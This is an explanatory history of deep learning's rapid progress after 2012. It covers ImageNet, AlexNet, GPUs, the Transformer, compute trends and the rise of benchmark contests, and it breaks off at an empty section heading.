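# What drove rapid progress in deep learning after 2012: benchmarks, compute and research competition

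## Background: what changed after 2012 and what needs explaining

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Training on examples adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs come close to the right ones, so nobody writes out the rules it follows. Small networks were already reading handwritten digits on bank cheques in the 1990s, but until about 2012 the best systems for most tasks relied on features that people had designed by hand. Deep networks replaced these systems in image recognition, speech and translation within a few years, and by late 2026 they were proving famous conjectures in mathematics. Proposed explanations for the speed of this change include cheaper computing power, larger data sets, better methods, public contests, and rivalry between universities, companies and countries.

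### How a neural network learns

*On the Origin of Deep Learning* (Wang and Raj, 2017) traces the artificial neuron, the basic part of a network, to 1943. That year, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a unit that multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. People had to set those weights by hand until Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958, which could adjust its own. A single perceptron can only separate its inputs with a straight boundary, so it cannot represent even "one or the other, but not both". Stacking units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer feed the next, removes that limit, provided each unit applies a non-linear function to its sum. The weights and the adjustable thresholds are the network's parameters.

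Training changes a network's parameters a little at a time. For example, a network might have one parameter, w = 0.5, and multiply its input by w. If the input is 2 and the right answer is 3, the network outputs 1 and its squared error is 4. Calculus gives the slope of the error with respect to w as −8, so raising w lowers the error. Raising w by a tenth of the slope's size, or 0.8, brings it to 1.3. The output is then 2.6 and the squared error 0.16. Training a real network repeats this step over millions of examples, adjusting every parameter at once.

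Backpropagation calculates all the slopes in a single backward pass by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back towards the input. Calculating each slope separately would mean running the network again for each parameter. Wang and Raj date the method to Paul Werbos in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition, and the sums for the units within one layer do not depend on each other. That suits the GPU, a graphics chip first built for computer games that does many simple calculations at once. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), an image network ran four times as fast on a GPU as on an ordinary processor in 2006, and Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland reached a sixtyfold speed-up in 2011.

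Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (single additions or multiplications). *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes two ways to estimate it. The first counts operations from the network's design. For a language model, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the backward pass takes about four more. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The second method multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the fraction of that speed they actually reach. It is rougher because companies often leave out these details. Epoch AI frequently assumed a fraction of 10%, and sometimes guessed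 the type of chip from the year of the paper. Its figures cover only the final training run, since researchers seldom report the compute used for experiments and failed attempts.

A benchmark is a fixed task with shared data and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Its designers keep part of the data, the test set, out of training and use it only for scoring. Otherwise a network with enough parameters could score perfectly by memorising its examples while learning little that applies to new ones. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark of the period, a system must name the object in a photograph. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million training images at a time when, as *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* (2017) notes, researchers were used to sets of about 10,000.

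### Two designs for reading text

Text is ordered and varies in length, so it is a poor fit for a network built for images of a fixed size. Before 2017, the standard network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and uses each word to update a running summary, stored as a list of numbers. Plain recurrent networks tended to lose information about distant words because the training signal shrinks as it travels back through the steps. A signal that keeps 90% of its strength at each step has less than 0.003% left after a hundred. The LSTM adds a memory cell with learned gates that control what enters, stays and leaves, so the signal can survive over many steps. But each summary still depends on the previous one, so training time grows in proportion to the length of the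 text, however many processors are available, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Engineers can train on many texts at once, but memory limits how many when the texts are long.

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, presented the Transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). It drops the running summary that recurrent networks keep. For each position in the text, the Transformer makes a comparison with every other position, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of what the other positions contain. Earlier systems had used this operation, called attention, as an aid to recurrent networks. Because the Transformer doesn't process the text step by step, it adds a list of numbers to each word to mark its place. An ordinary feed-forward network follows the attention step, and *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (2019) describes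 how the design stacks several such pairs. A GPU can work on all positions at the same time, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so 100 words need 10,000 comparisons and 1,000 words need a million. The first Transformer set a new record in translation quality after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs.

### From ImageNet to the Riemann hypothesis

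The main dates are these.

- 2012: A University of Toronto team wins the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a deep network trained on GPUs. Its error rate is 16.4%, and *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) puts the improvement at about ten percentage points. By 2015 the best networks reach about 5%, close to the human rate.
- 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
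- 2017: The Transformer appears.
- 2020: OpenAI presents GPT-3, which can attempt a new task from a few examples typed into its prompt.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT. By this time developers build a language model in two stages: pre-training on a very large general data set, then post-training on chosen examples or by reward.
- 2024: OpenAI releases o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which post-training by reward has taught to work through a problem at length before answering.
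- 2026: AI systems settle several of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, provides a rough common scale for the later entries. It times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, put it at about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025 and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities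 are improving rapidly*, reported a faster doubling, about every 3.6 months, and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks are tidier than most real work, and that models do substantially worse when people judge their output as a whole than when an automatic check scores it. The trend is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The recent speed-up may also partly reflect the subjects measured. Epoch AI's *Have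 AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but those measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and assign the reward.

The most striking result came in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and he released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library ran several independent checkers on the proof within a day and certified it as correct. Understanding AI's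 *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, two months earlier. Both problems carry a million-dollar prize.

Results on everyday research work are more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, could finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

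### An old method and a late take-off

Backpropagation was widely known by 1986, convolutional networks (AlexNet's type of image network) were reading digits by 1990, and the LSTM dates from 1997. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) says researchers in effect "rediscovered" these tools in the 2010s, after the tools had lain comparatively dormant for a long time. If the central ideas were in place by the 1990s, why did rapid progress begin only around 2012?

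The textbook's answer is that data and computation became cheap. The web produced images and text in bulk, and GPUs made it affordable to train on them. This is surely a large part of the explanation, since it accounts for the timing, which the ideas alone cannot. But *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the hardware explanation "obviously" incomplete, because the breakthrough of 2010 to 2012 involved many other innovations, and much of the later progress came from engineering, such as ways to keep training stable, faster algorithms, and dozens of small changes to network designs. Dropout, which Wang and Raj date to 2012, was one of the innovations added to an old method. It switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any few of them.

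Other writers offer longer lists. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) names five factors, including programming languages that let a beginner write a working prototype quickly, and *Deep Learning for Computational Chemistry* adds open-source code for training on GPUs. These lists mix factors that affect a model in different ways. Training images are used directly in a training run, while a convenient programming language makes new designs easier to try and affects the finished model only through the designs people then find.

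Epoch AI usefully separates the three primary factors in AI progress (compute, data and algorithms) from funding and talent, which influence them. Researchers usually express the gain from better algorithms in units of compute. For example, an improvement that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the training compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 10. This fall in the compute needed is called algorithmic progress, though many estimates of it also include gains from better data. Benchmarks, competition, money, and the habit of publishing papers and code matter to the extent that they increased or improved one of the three primary factors, or made that happen sooner.

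Adding the effect of competition to the effects of compute and better methods can count the same progress twice. Suppose a company's new model performs as well as its old recipe would have with 1,000 times the compute. The company used 100 times as much compute as before, so better methods account for the remaining factor of 10. Counted in factors of ten, compute supplied two and methods one. A historian then learns that the executives approved the bigger budget because a rival had just won a benchmark, and credits competition with two factors of ten as well. The total is now five, although the gain was only three, because competition acted through the compute already counted. Its effect depends on how much compute the company would have used without the rival. If falling prices would have led it to use ten times as much anyway, competition explains one of the two factors of ten already credited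 to compute.

In practice, causes are harder to separate because effects can become causes. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* argues that the 2012 breakthrough attracted researchers and capital around 2016, and that this influx drove later progress. Researchers also need compute both for the experiments that lead to better methods and for the final training run. By 2026, models had become an input too, with OpenAI counting coding agents among the inputs to its research, alongside data, human labour and compute.

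Evidence on the direct inputs is mostly numerical. Records of chips, data sets and training runs show how fast each input grew. Researchers also train one design at many sizes to fit scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute. They estimate the contribution of better methods by statistically comparing models from different years and by retraining old and new designs side by side. Some of these experiments are ablations, which remove or swap one component to measure what it contributed. Much of this work measures progress by benchmark scores, so researchers have collected new test sets to check whether high scores on old ones carry over to fresh data. Evidence on the indirect causes includes participants' recollections, the records of the agencies and universities that ran the contests, counts of who published what, models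 that relate discoveries to the number of researchers and experiments, and episodes in which a company or government changed course after a rival's success. Claims about competition or benchmarks depend far more on timing, testimony and comparison with other fields, because researchers can retrain a 2012 network on today's chips but cannot rerun the decade without the ImageNet contest.

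## What participants and archives say about the 2012 ImageNet result

Most histories of deep learning start the boom with AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that won the ImageNet contest in autumn 2012. In memoirs and interviews, the people involved mostly agree that the result came from neural networks, a very large data set and GPUs coming together for the first time. The contest's organisers archived the scores and each team's description of its method, so readers can check parts of these accounts.

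### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet project in 2007, as a new professor at Princeton. She had earlier built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and had seen that vision programs did better when trained on more images and more varied ones. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, which draws on Li's memoir, recounts that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". Many researchers doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images.

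Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges them in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. The pictures came from image search engines, but only about one result in ten showed the right thing, so people had to check them. The first plan was to have undergraduates do the checking. Li and Deng calculate in *Where have we been?* (2017) that checking 10,000 candidate images three times for each of 40,000 categories, at two images a second, would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years for one person working without a break. Li and her student Jia Deng also considered letting a program help with the sorting, but concluded that a data set made that way could only match the best programs of the time.

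Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, saved the project. About 49,000 workers from 167 countries took part. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) describes how the researchers kept the labels accurate. Workers saw a definition and a set of candidate images, and marked the images that contained the object. For each category, at least ten people voted on a first sample, and the researchers used those votes to calculate how reliable a given tally was. If two out of two workers said yes, a picture was 97% likely to show a cat but only 83% likely to show a Burmese cat, so pictures in the harder category needed more votes. A separate group of people then checked images from 80 randomly chosen categories and found that 99.7% of the images were labeled correctly. The 2009 version held 3.2 million images, and the collection later grew to 14 million in nearly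 22,000 categories.

ImageNet had a cool reception. The main computer vision conference of 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk, and Li turned to a contest to attract attention. She and her colleagues modelled it on PASCAL VOC, an older and smaller contest. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) compares the two as they were in 2010, when PASCAL VOC had 20 categories and 19,737 images and the ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories and 1.46 million images. Each program made up to five guesses per image and scored an error only if the right label was not among them. This "top-5" error rate suits photographs that show several things but carry one label. The stricter "top-1" rate counts only the first guess.

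In 2010, eleven teams entered, and the best had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2011, only four entered, and the best error rate was 25.8%. Both winners fed hand-designed features, such as patterns of edges around points in the image, to a support vector machine, a standard method for drawing boundaries between categories. Li wrote in her memoir that by then it was "time to start wondering if we'd lost" the bet.

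Hand-designed features were still improving slowly in 2012, although that year's scores seem at first to support her. Apart from the Toronto entry, the best result was an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. But the organisers had changed 90 of the categories, and the new contest was probably harder. The 2011 winners, from Xerox's European research centre, entered again in 2012 with partners from the French institute INRIA. In the team description that ImageNet published with the results, they reported that their new training method was about 2 points better than the previous year's, yet their error rate in the contest was 27.1%.

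### CUDA and two gaming cards

In 2006 Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, announced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, hoped that scientists would use CUDA for work such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the expense. Understanding AI, quoting the journalist Stephen Witt, reports that Nvidia's share price had fallen 70% by the end of 2008 and that CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. So in 2012 CUDA was a struggling product for a different market, though neural networks came to depend on it.

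*CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), a history from the Computer History Museum, describes how the Toronto team came to use ImageNet. Ilya Sutskever, a graduate student of Geoffrey Hinton's, believed that neural networks would keep improving as their training data grew, and ImageNet offered a way to test this. His fellow student Alex Krizhevsky had already written CUDA code that trained a convolutional network on small images, and in 2011 Sutskever persuaded him to try ImageNet. Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and spent about a year adjusting and retraining it. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky made it work, "and I got the Nobel Prize".

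Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their network on two GTX 580s, graphics cards sold for gaming, with three gigabytes of memory each. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), a reprint of their 2012 paper with new opening and closing remarks, explains that the network was too big for one card. They put half of it on each card, and the cards exchanged results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and went through the 1.2 million training images about 90 times.

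### What was new in the network

AlexNet's convolutional design was old. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image and uses the same weights at every position, so it needs far fewer parameters than a layer that connects every pixel to every unit. Yann LeCun had built the early digit-reading networks, and his 1998 document-reading network had seven layers and 60,000 parameters. AlexNet, which Understanding AI calls "simply far larger", had eight layers and 60 million parameters.

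Depth mattered more to AlexNet's accuracy than a count of parameters would suggest. Each of its five convolutional layers holds no more than 1% of the network's parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the three fully connected layers at the end. Yet when Krizhevsky and colleagues removed any one of the middle convolutional layers, top-1 error rose by about 2 percentage points.

A network of this size took a long time to train and could memorise its training images. Rectified units helped with the training time. Older networks passed each unit's sum through an S-shaped curve such as tanh, which flattens out for large inputs. At an input of 3 the slope of tanh is only about 0.01, and because training relies on slopes, a unit with an input that large hardly learns. A rectified unit outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope is 1 for every positive input. "ImageNet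 Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" reports that a four-layer network with rectified units reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, six times faster than the same network with tanh units, and that the factor varies with the network's design. A sixfold speedup is equivalent to having about six times the compute.

The team used dropout and data augmentation to keep the network from memorising the training images. During training, dropout switched off each unit in the first two fully connected layers with a probability of one half for each image. After training, the network used all the units and halved their outputs, which roughly averages the predictions of the many smaller networks created by switching units off. Dropout about doubled the number of training steps. To augment the data, the team cropped random 224 by 224 pixel pieces from 256 by 256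 images, mirrored some of them and varied the colours slightly. With 32 possible positions across, 32 down and two orientations, cropping and mirroring yield 2,048 versions of each image. These versions are nearly identical, so they help much less than 2,048 times as much real data would.

The paper reports what several of the other choices contributed, in percentage points of error.

| Change | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
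|---|---|---|
| Spreading the network over two GPUs, instead of using convolutional layers half as wide on one | 1.7 lower | 1.2 lower |
| Averaging predictions over ten pieces of each test image | 1.5 lower | 1.3 lower |
| Damping a unit when neighbouring units respond strongly | 1.4 lower | 1.2 lower |
| Letting the regions that summarise neighbouring outputs overlap | 0.4 lower | 0.3 lower |
| Varying the colours of training images | over 1 lower | not given |

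The four top-5 gains add up to 4.0 points, though it may not be fair to add them. AlexNet's lead over the best published result on the 2010 contest images was 8.7 points (17.0% against 25.7%), so these refinements explain less than half of it.

Dropout and the random cropping may well have mattered more, but the paper gives no figures for them. It reports only that the network overfitted substantially when either was removed, and that without cropping the team would have had to use much smaller networks. Rectified units made it practical to experiment with networks of this size. It is hard to divide the credit between methods and resources, because these improvements in method let two students use more data and more computing power.

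### Why sources disagree about the error rate

Some accounts give AlexNet's winning error rate as 15.3% and others as 16.4%. Both are correct, because the team submitted two entries. A single network of the kind the paper describes had an error rate of 18.2% on the 2012 validation images, which in the team's experience gave nearly the same rates as the test images. Averaging the predictions of five such networks lowered the rate to 16.4%. Adding two more networks, first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of 15 million images, lowered it to 15.3%. The official results list 0.16422 for the entry that used only the supplied data and 0.15315 for the entry with extra data. The best rival, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, had an error rate of 0.26172.

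The paper's abstract gives an error rate of 15.3%, while Russakovsky and colleagues, and textbooks such as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), give 16.4%. The 16.4% figure is better for comparing methods because it was achieved without extra training data, and ISI's description mentions none. It puts the margin over ISI at 9.8 points instead of 10.9. Without averaging several networks, a single one would still have won by about 8 points, even though ISI combined several classifiers.

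Other figures come from the 2010 images, which the team used for most of its experiments because that was the only year with published test answers. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports 17.0% on those images. The abstract on the conference's website gives 18.9% and describes a network with 500,000 units and two fully connected layers, while the paper's network has 650,000 and three. The abstract probably summarizes an earlier version.

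The win doesn't seem to have been a fluke of scoring. The ImageNet organisers' later analysis found that the Toronto entry beat ISI on nearly all categories. On a version of ImageNet with 10,184 categories, a slightly deeper network had a top-5 error rate of 40.9%, compared with 60.9% for the best published result.

Krizhevsky presented the result at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. Hsu writes that veteran vision researchers were unconvinced, though LeCun, who was in the audience, called it "an unequivocal turning point". The field's response is easier to establish than the reaction in the room. In 2013, 24 teams entered the contest, more than in the previous three years combined, and the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Oxford's error rate fell from 27.0% to 15.2% in one year, and the University of Amsterdam's fell from 29.6% to 14.3%. Andrew Howard, a consultant who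 entered alone, had an error rate of 13.6%, which would have won the year before. The Toronto team had made its GPU code public, which surely helped. The winning error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers ended the contest.

### Speech, DanNet and the argument over priority

Neural networks trained on GPUs had succeeded before AlexNet. In 2009 Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network to recognise speech, and the quality of the results surprised him. He told Witt that he had urged a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards, but that Nvidia refused when he then asked for a free one.

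Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland built DanNet, a convolutional network trained on GPUs, which won four image recognition contests before AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Hsu places all four wins in 2011. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, date them from 15 May 2011 to 20 September 2012, ten days before the ImageNet contest. Schmidhuber has long cited these wins to argue that the revolution in computer vision began with DanNet.

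The dates support him on the narrow question of who first won vision contests with such a network. Krizhevsky and colleagues cite two papers by the Swiss group, call their own two-GPU design "somewhat similar" to Cireşan's, and mention its near-human result on handwritten digits. The usual reply is that the earlier results had less influence. Hsu writes that DanNet's wins were on smaller data sets and "were not able to move the field". Matthew Zeiler, who won the ImageNet contest in 2013, similarly said that the speech results were promising but didn't take off publicly as much as the ImageNet win did.

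This reply is reasonable as history, but anyone making it accepts that the technical step came earlier. It also can't establish which network was better, because the ImageNet contest never compared the two on the same images. Schmidhuber's group didn't enter the contest between 2010 and 2012.

Dotan and Milli argue that success in a contest never justifies a change of method by itself, since researchers must first decide that the contest matters. They think the 2012 ImageNet contest changed the field when earlier ones hadn't because its size made it seem hard enough that success on it would carry over to other tasks. Sutskever later said it had been "so clear" that doing really well on ImageNet would mean solving image recognition. Dotan and Milli also criticize the contest for rewarding accuracy without counting the data or computing power used, conditions under which deep learning does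 best. In their view, the win therefore could not show that deep learning was better in general.

They are right about the scoring, but the organisers can't have designed the contest to suit neural networks, since no deep network entered in the first two years and Li recalled that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact". Rival teams had the same images and were free to buy the same graphics cards. AlexNet's win showed that neural networks were better than the other methods in the contest at turning more data and computation into accuracy, and this ability was what mattered in the following decade.

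### How far to trust the story of three factors

In an interview at the Computer History Museum in September 2024, Li called 2012 the moment when "three fundamental elements of modern AI converged for the first time", meaning neural networks, big data and GPUs. Hsu's history for the same museum and Understanding AI give the same account. The three sources are only partly independent. Understanding AI relies on Li's interview and memoir and on Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. Hsu lists both books as references, and Hinton reviewed Hsu's text before publication. The people who lost in 2012 appear mostly in the contest archive, which records their methods but not their views on the result.

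Hindsight has also simplified participants' accounts. Ten years after the contest, Hinton told VentureBeat that "what we had believed all along was correct", and Li said that her group had believed its hypothesis was right, though her memoir describes real doubt in 2011. The hypothesis probably did not concern neural networks. Li and Deng's 2017 slides list breakthroughs in object recognition among the expected outcomes of ImageNet, but put the return of neural networks under "Unexpected Outcomes". ImageNet's builders were right that scale would matter, but they did not foresee that neural networks would make use of it. Li and Deng also acknowledge in the slides that few researchers had used the WordNet hierarchy, which the 2009 paper had presented as one of the data set's main strengths.

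Statements from before the boom deserve more weight because they were made without knowing the outcome. In 2012, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* predicted that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton based this on their own experiments, in which results had improved each time they made the network larger and trained it longer.

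Three projects from the same two years each lacked one of the three factors and so provide a further check, though they involved different tasks and can be compared only loosely. DanNet had a deep network and GPUs but smaller data sets, and it won contests without persuading the field to adopt deep networks. The University of Amsterdam had ImageNet and a GPU but no neural network. In 2011 it trained a support vector machine on a GPU and won the part of the contest in which programs must also draw a box around the object, with 42.5% errors. A year later AlexNet made 34.2% errors on that task. Google had a neural network and plenty of data but used ordinary processors. In June 2012 its researchers reported a network with a billion connections, running on 16,000 processors, that had learned to recognise cats in YouTube videos. This suggests that GPUs were not strictly necessary for a company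 that could afford thousands of processors, though the two graduate students who worked on AlexNet needed them.

The participants' accounts don't settle which factor mattered most. In the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called Li's labelled data "the essential missing ingredient". Five years later Hinton told VentureBeat, speaking of the whole decade, that "it's all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". The 2012 paper can't settle the question either, because it doesn't report how the same network performs with a tenth of the images or a tenth of the training time.

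## How benchmarks came to organise the field

AlexNet's score could change minds in 2012 because researchers already accepted contest scores as evidence. American speech researchers had adopted this practice about 25 years earlier, when their field needed a way to win back its funding, and other branches of AI then took it up. Some writers credit the practice with much of deep learning's later rapid progress. Others agree that it sped up progress but blame it for leaving the field with a single approach.

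### Pierce's letter and the first speech contests

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter criticising speech recognition research. He compared its appeal to funders with that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer". He also complained that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and that nobody gained any sure knowledge from them. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, report that Pierce's criticism largely ended American funders' interest in such work until 1986, apart from one last attempt between 1972 and 1975.

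Funding continued elsewhere in AI. DARPA, the US defence research agency, made large grants to a few universities and imposed few conditions. According to a history that DARPA itself commissioned, its managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they relied on cues such as how nervous a speaker seemed and how other grant holders reacted. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior language researchers remember "patient money" and demonstrations that impressed people because no machine had done such a thing before. Companies had invested heavily in expert systems, which are programs that reason from hand-written rules. When these disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, the grants stopped too.

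DARPA still wanted speech recognition, and in 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed, the team with the most words right would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. The practice became known as the common task framework. The score was crude, since missing "not" counted the same as missing "the", but every team was scored the same way.

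The two entrants in 1987 were Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, with a system based on hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies, with a hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model treats speech as audio produced by a hidden sequence of sounds. It is trained on recordings to estimate how likely one sound is to follow another and how likely each sound is to produce a given stretch of audio. Systems of this kind choose the words that make P(audio | words) × P(words) as large as possible. The first factor measures how well the words would account for the recording, and the second measures how common that sequence of words is. "Write a letter" and "right a letter" sound the same, so the first factor can't separate them, but the second is far larger for "write a letter", so the system can choose it without a hand-written rule. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the leading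 speech researcher, Liberman credits him with persuading speech and language engineers to adopt this approach and with promoting competitive evaluation as a way of doing research.

BBN's model won narrowly, perhaps by luck. Five more teams competed in 1988, and the statistical model won decisively. John Makhoul, who helped to build it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The models dated from the 1960s, but for most of the time since then computers had been too slow and recordings too scarce to train them properly. As in 2012, an old method won a contest once there was enough data and computing power to train it well.

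### From speech to handwriting, text and photographs

Researchers shared test data before DARPA promoted the practice. The statistician Donoho (2023) notes in *Data Science at the Singularity* that Bill Highleyman was already sharing a data set in the late 1950s, and that some of the recipients were in effect competing on it. Machine learning researchers also came to the practice by their own route, which Hardt and Recht (2021) trace in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* to the UCI repository, a collection of data sets that the graduate student David Aha put online for anyone to download. Researchers used it to rank their programs on test sets. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA with the authority and money to make the practice a norm.

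Computer vision followed in the early 1990s. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs introduced MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that improved on one from the US standards agency NIST, and for some years it was the standard test for new methods. Academic conferences began to hold contests without DARPA, and companies paid for some of them. Koch and Peterson write that papers eventually needed a record score, rather than theoretical novelty, to get into the major conferences, though a record didn't guarantee acceptance. When Li's group launched the ImageNet contest in 2010, potential entrants already knew the format.

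Language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* remember the shift to benchmarks as coming in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when statistical methods were displacing rules and the field was growing fast. They disagree about the reason: some said that newcomers from statistics and machine learning brought benchmarks with them, while others said that the field had grown too large for everybody to know everybody and needed a new way to keep track of progress. If the second group is right, growth was partly a cause of benchmarks as well as a result of them.

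### What a shared score changes

*When black box algorithms are (not) appropriate* (2020) describes the common task framework as a quick way for researchers to settle debates between rival camps. Linguists and engineers could have debated for decades whether speech recognition needs rules of grammar, but a contest gave them an answer within two years. Benchmark results could also overcome prejudice. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls "a lot of stigma" around deep learning and thinks the field might have taken many more years to accept it without striking results on a benchmark that people understood.

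Benchmarks also helped newcomers, because someone with the data and the scoring rule can compete without a famous supervisor or a place in DARPA's circle, as the consultant who entered the 2013 ImageNet contest alone did. Liberman, a former Bell Labs researcher who has often lectured on this history, says that taking part in DARPA's evaluations became so valuable that many groups joined without any DARPA money. He credits Wayne, not Sears, with the idea, and thinks no other sort of speech programme could have won American funding at the time. A manager could use a chart of falling error rates to show that the money was producing results, and so could ask for more the following year.

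Liberman also describes an apparently unplanned effect of the regular tests. One colleague complained that they were "like being in first grade again", but researchers who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour. At eight hours a day and 250 days a year, that is 2,000 scores a year instead of two, and each score shows the researcher whether the latest change helped.

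Donoho thinks that ease of copying also separates machine learning from other fields that have held contests. Researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete on a common score, a combination he calls frictionless reproducibility. In his view, progress slows if any one of these is missing. A group that shares data and code without a contest has no agreed definition of an improvement. The Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest that ended in 2009, had data and a score, but its teams did not widely share code and so could not build on each other's work. Medical researchers may publish their methods and results but keep patient records private. With all three in place, a researcher can rerun another institution's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something, and post a new score.

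Benjamin Recht, a machine learning researcher and Hardt's co-author, agrees with Donoho and gives a reason why the practice suits a field with so little theory. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026) he writes that a successful paper claims that some method predicts Y from X, on data that colleagues find hard. The opposite claim, that nothing can predict Y from X, is almost worthless, because somebody will soon change the set-up slightly and succeed. The field therefore advances by showing that methods work, and shared data and code let others check the results. In *metascience of pull requests* (2025) he compares the practice to distributed optimisation, in which many workers search for a better solution in parallel. The comparison helps explain both sides of the argument about benchmarks. If every worker starts from the best solution so far, they find nearby improvements quickly, but few of them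 look elsewhere.

Donoho's boldest claim is that progress could not have happened within a decade without this combination. He bases it on nearly fifty years of watching the field and on his impression that progress is slower where one ingredient is missing, not on measurements. His own history also complicates the claim, because he says that contests took speech, face and fingerprint recognition from poor performance to human level before deep learning arrived, even though some DARPA contests let entrants keep their code and methods secret. (Koch and Peterson write that every team in the speech contests shared its methods, so the rules may have varied.) Code sharing may have done more to speed up such gains than to make them possible.

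### Preprints, shared code and free software

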